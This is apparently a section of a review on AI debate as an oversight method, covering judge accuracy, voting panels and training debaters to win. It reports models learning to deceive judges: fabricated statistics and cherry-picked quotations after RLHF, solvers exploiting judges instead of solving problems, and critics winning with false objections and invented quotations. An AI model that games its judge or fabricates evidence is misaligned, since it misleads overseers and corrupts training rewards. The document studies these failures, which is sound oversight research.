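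84 ÷ 16 = 5.25 points

Kenton and colleagues argue that catching wrong answers matters most when the verdicts will be used to train a model, because accepting a wrong answer would reinforce the model's mistakes. That seems right, and it means judging a procedure by more than its average accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims. In the three pairs of models where debate worked, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. In the two pairs where it failed, checking dropped once a critic took part. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

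Nobody can say which condition matters more, because there are only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two. Still, the explanation fits the story experiments, where debaters are guaranteed an advantage over the judge because they have access to the text, and software does part of the checking. Debaters arguing about a proof have neither that guaranteed advantage nor help from software.

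### People and AI models as judges

Whether AI models can replace human judges depends heavily on the model. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one AI judge with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. The larger models had little to gain because most of them already had the facts.

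The researchers therefore instructed some judges to hold a false belief. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told these judges to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may reflect how each model balances the two instructions more than how open it is to evidence.

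Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result from GPT-4o. When they gave it the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it was right after 78.5% of debates if the debaters knew about the assigned persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, it was right after 69.8%, almost the same as people (70.1%). But a model playing a sceptic still has the knowledge it was trained on, so its success doesn't show that a human sceptic would be as easy to correct.

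### Checklists and longer debates

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges work through a checklist before deciding, covering the evidence, the logic and each side's replies. Legal researchers have proposed similar aids for courtroom judges. Nobody has tested such a checklist in these debates, and the link between physical evidence and accuracy depends too much on one story to count as a test. A checklist that only warned judges about jargon or length would probably help little, because judges who noticed the style were no more accurate.

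Asking AI judges to reason before they answer isn't a reliable fix either. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, it made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. More capable judges may benefit more, since the judges that gained from debate in Elasky and colleagues' study were the ones that checked the critic's claims.

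The evidence for longer debates is also mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs of models where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In 2026, however, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra reply from the player who wrote the solution helped more when the judge was weak. A weakened judge was nearly as accurate with the extra reply as the standard judge was without it. They measured this while training the players, who could learn to use the extra turn. This may explain why the experiments with untrained debaters showed no such benefit.

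### Several judges

Voting looks like the best-supported remedy for human judges, but most of the gain in accuracy comes from the debate itself. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so a simple vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four.

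If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right this often:

0.613³ + 3 × 0.613² × 0.387 = 67%

The simple vote fell short of that, as one would expect if some questions misled most of the judges at once. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help: accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

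AI judges make many of the same mistakes, so having them vote corrects few errors. *SLMJury* (2026) compares how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from expanding AI panels from three judges to seven.

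Discussion among AI judges can make their verdicts less accurate. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, each judge began with an assigned true or false belief, and the judges discussed their verdicts after the debate. In panels of three, judges who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

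This could mean that the wrong positions were more persuasive, which would contradict the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, because the difference wasn't significant after the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22), and judges with a false belief may have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. With seven judges, those in a mistaken minority corrected themselves 27.8% of the time, while those in a correct minority gave in 11.1% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. Either kind of variety could help by making the judges less likely to all share an error that a false-side debater could use to win the whole panel.

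## What happens when models are trained to win

A judge's mistake in a debate produces one wrong answer, but if the verdict is also the reward in training, the model learns to repeat whatever won. Irving and colleagues proposed training models this way. A model debates a copy of itself, a judge picks the winner, and training makes the winning kind of argument more likely. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a lie that wins gets the same reward as a well-chosen quotation that wins.

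Whether training models to win helps the true side depends partly on whether debaters choose their own answers. Suppose the true side wins 70% of the time. A model free to choose wins more often by picking the true answer, so training pushes it to pick that answer. A model with an assigned answer can only learn to argue better for it. Over many debates it practises both sides, so the true side's advantage grows only if practice improves the true arguments more than the false ones.

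### Training without an opponent

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a model that learned from verdicts on its own arguments, with no opponent to contradict it. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, QuALITY questions with two options, and it had to choose one and argue for it. Its reward came from a separate reward model, which predicted how people would rate the argument. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers.

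They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the model's answers before and after training. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers far more often:

| What the reward model had learned from | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
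|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and it contradicted itself less. It also picked out fragments of the real passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

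One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, with quotations full of figures about the British and Australian economies. These statistics convinced an evaluator, but Wen and colleagues describe them as fabricated. Even genuine figures would not have supported the answer, because they concern national economies rather than publishers' income.

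In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut stories off at about a tenth of the average story's length, so for 86% to 88% of questions the model never received the text it needed. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that the limits were deliberate, since human evaluators can't read everything either.

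The human results still show that a model can learn to fool people who have the passage but little time. They are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because this model had almost no way to earn rewards by being right. The setup resembles consultancy without quote checking. If whoever gives the reward can't tell real quotations from invented ones, training won't favour the real ones.

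### Training against an opponent

Radhakrishnan trained debaters at Anthropic but found no significant gain in judge accuracy (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find a significant gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used hard QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. Each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches.

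The researchers first trained the debater, Llama-3-8B, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. In self-play, they sampled two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each, and recorded the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side. They then trained the debater to make the version that led to higher confidence more likely. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They did not use the answer key to reward the debaters.

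The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. When it debated a copy of itself on the 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the earlier version (p < 10⁻⁶), so the true side's advantage grew. Training also raised consultants' win rate from 36% to about 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

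After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the text, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' trend was barely significant. Almost everything a trained consultant quoted in its second speech (98%) repeated quotes from its first. The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o. Win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater, compared with 0.51 for consultants, apparently because consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

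More quotation doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. In one published debate, two trained copies argued over whether a family is travelling as missionaries or to make money. One side quoted a woman who looks forward to having many babies, and the other quoted a grandfather boasting about a fortune he had already made. Neither quotation shows why the family is travelling. The word counts also combine both sides, so they can't show whether the false side learned to take fewer passages out of context or more.

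Arnesen and colleagues tried to find out how much the opponent's replies contributed by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. These are the judge's average accuracies over the course of training:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
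| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore came from hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant saw the other's argument. The other two points may reflect the replies or the different training. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and there were no replies. The true side seems to have won mainly because it had better evidence, and exposing the false side seems to have added little.

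Reedi and colleagues, who improved debaters' instructions instead of training models, also tested whether rewarding persuasion is worse than rewarding truth. They ran the same tournament with two scoring rules. Under the persuasion rule, a set of instructions gained rating points by winning. Under the truth rule, two sets of instructions were scored as a team and gained points when the judge chose the correct answer, with more points for hard questions.

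The instructions selected for persuasion did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth, and their drop in accuracy from old questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller. This is encouraging because selecting for persuasion needs no answer key. But some runs used only three or five questions, and a team can do well on so few by luck, which would exaggerate the drop for instructions selected for truth. The true side's advantage grew as the instructions became more persuasive, subject to the earlier reservations about inept debaters and the late rise of deceptive instructions.

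### When a derivation takes the place of a quotation

Matching words can't check a derivation, so training on mathematics, programming or logic depends more on the judge's own ability.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would give accurate rewards on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, without training any models. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, judges' scores for recognising incorrect solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, while their scores for recognising correct ones rose by only 4 to 7.

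This imbalance suits training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up by the same team, added a mathematical analysis and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues also trained models on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which attacked it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver is on the true side if its solution is right; otherwise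 the critic is.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed this much of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

The gain is only about two points, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. What happened after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the solver kept winning more votes while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to influence the judge by means other than mathematics, and the true side's advantage shrank. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the true side roughly kept its advantage. On tasks with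 no answer key, nobody could see when accuracy had peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer.

In another version, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak with or without a critic. They suggest that the solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by making a wrong answer convincing. This supports the idea that false answers are harder to defend, at least early in training, before the solver has learned to exploit the judge.

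Comparing two answers was less useful here than in the story experiments. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one. A second solution may give the judge no new evidence, only another polished argument that it can't check.

Exposing a flaw is also less decisive in mathematics, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. Even after the critic points out a real mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem to know whether the mistake changed the answer.

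Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The true side's advantage shrank, at least when the solution was correct. Solutions can still become more accurate when the judge rejects too many of them, both correct and incorrect, as long as it accepts correct ones slightly more often. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which would leave a critic few real mistakes to find.

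### Restricting the critic

Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem in their early trials, when the critic could write as much as it liked. Its objections grew longer, and because the judge was biased towards long answers, the critic soon won on almost every problem. They report that accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, training doesn't reward the solver for being correct.

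Limits of 50 to 150 words on the critic's visible text stopped it from overwhelming the judge. The researchers think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players. They also acknowledge that a short limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, in which case the judge may accept a wrong solution.

Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against the solution. This happened because a critic gets no reward for persuading the judge that a solution is right.

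Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. This aim is more modest than that of the original proposal, where honesty should be the best strategy for both players. It may be enough if the solver's answers become more honest. But the same model plays both roles, and the experiment measured only whether final answers were correct, so it can't show whether a habit of making false objections spreads to the model's other behaviour.

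With an even weaker judge, the critic often made false claims about what the solution contained, including invented quotations. Because the solution is also a text, a quote checker like the one in the story experiments could catch some of these claims, but not false claims about the mathematics.

Another possible remedy is to change the rules of the debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. The tasks involved long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

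Part of the difficulty lies with the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train two more critics on solutions from a fixed model. One earned rewards for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and learned to do this reasonably well. The other earned rewards when the judge reached the correct verdict, and improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge either was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

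Human judges might be easier to convince, but training takes far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI judges, so they have doubts about leaving this kind of training entirely to AI judges.
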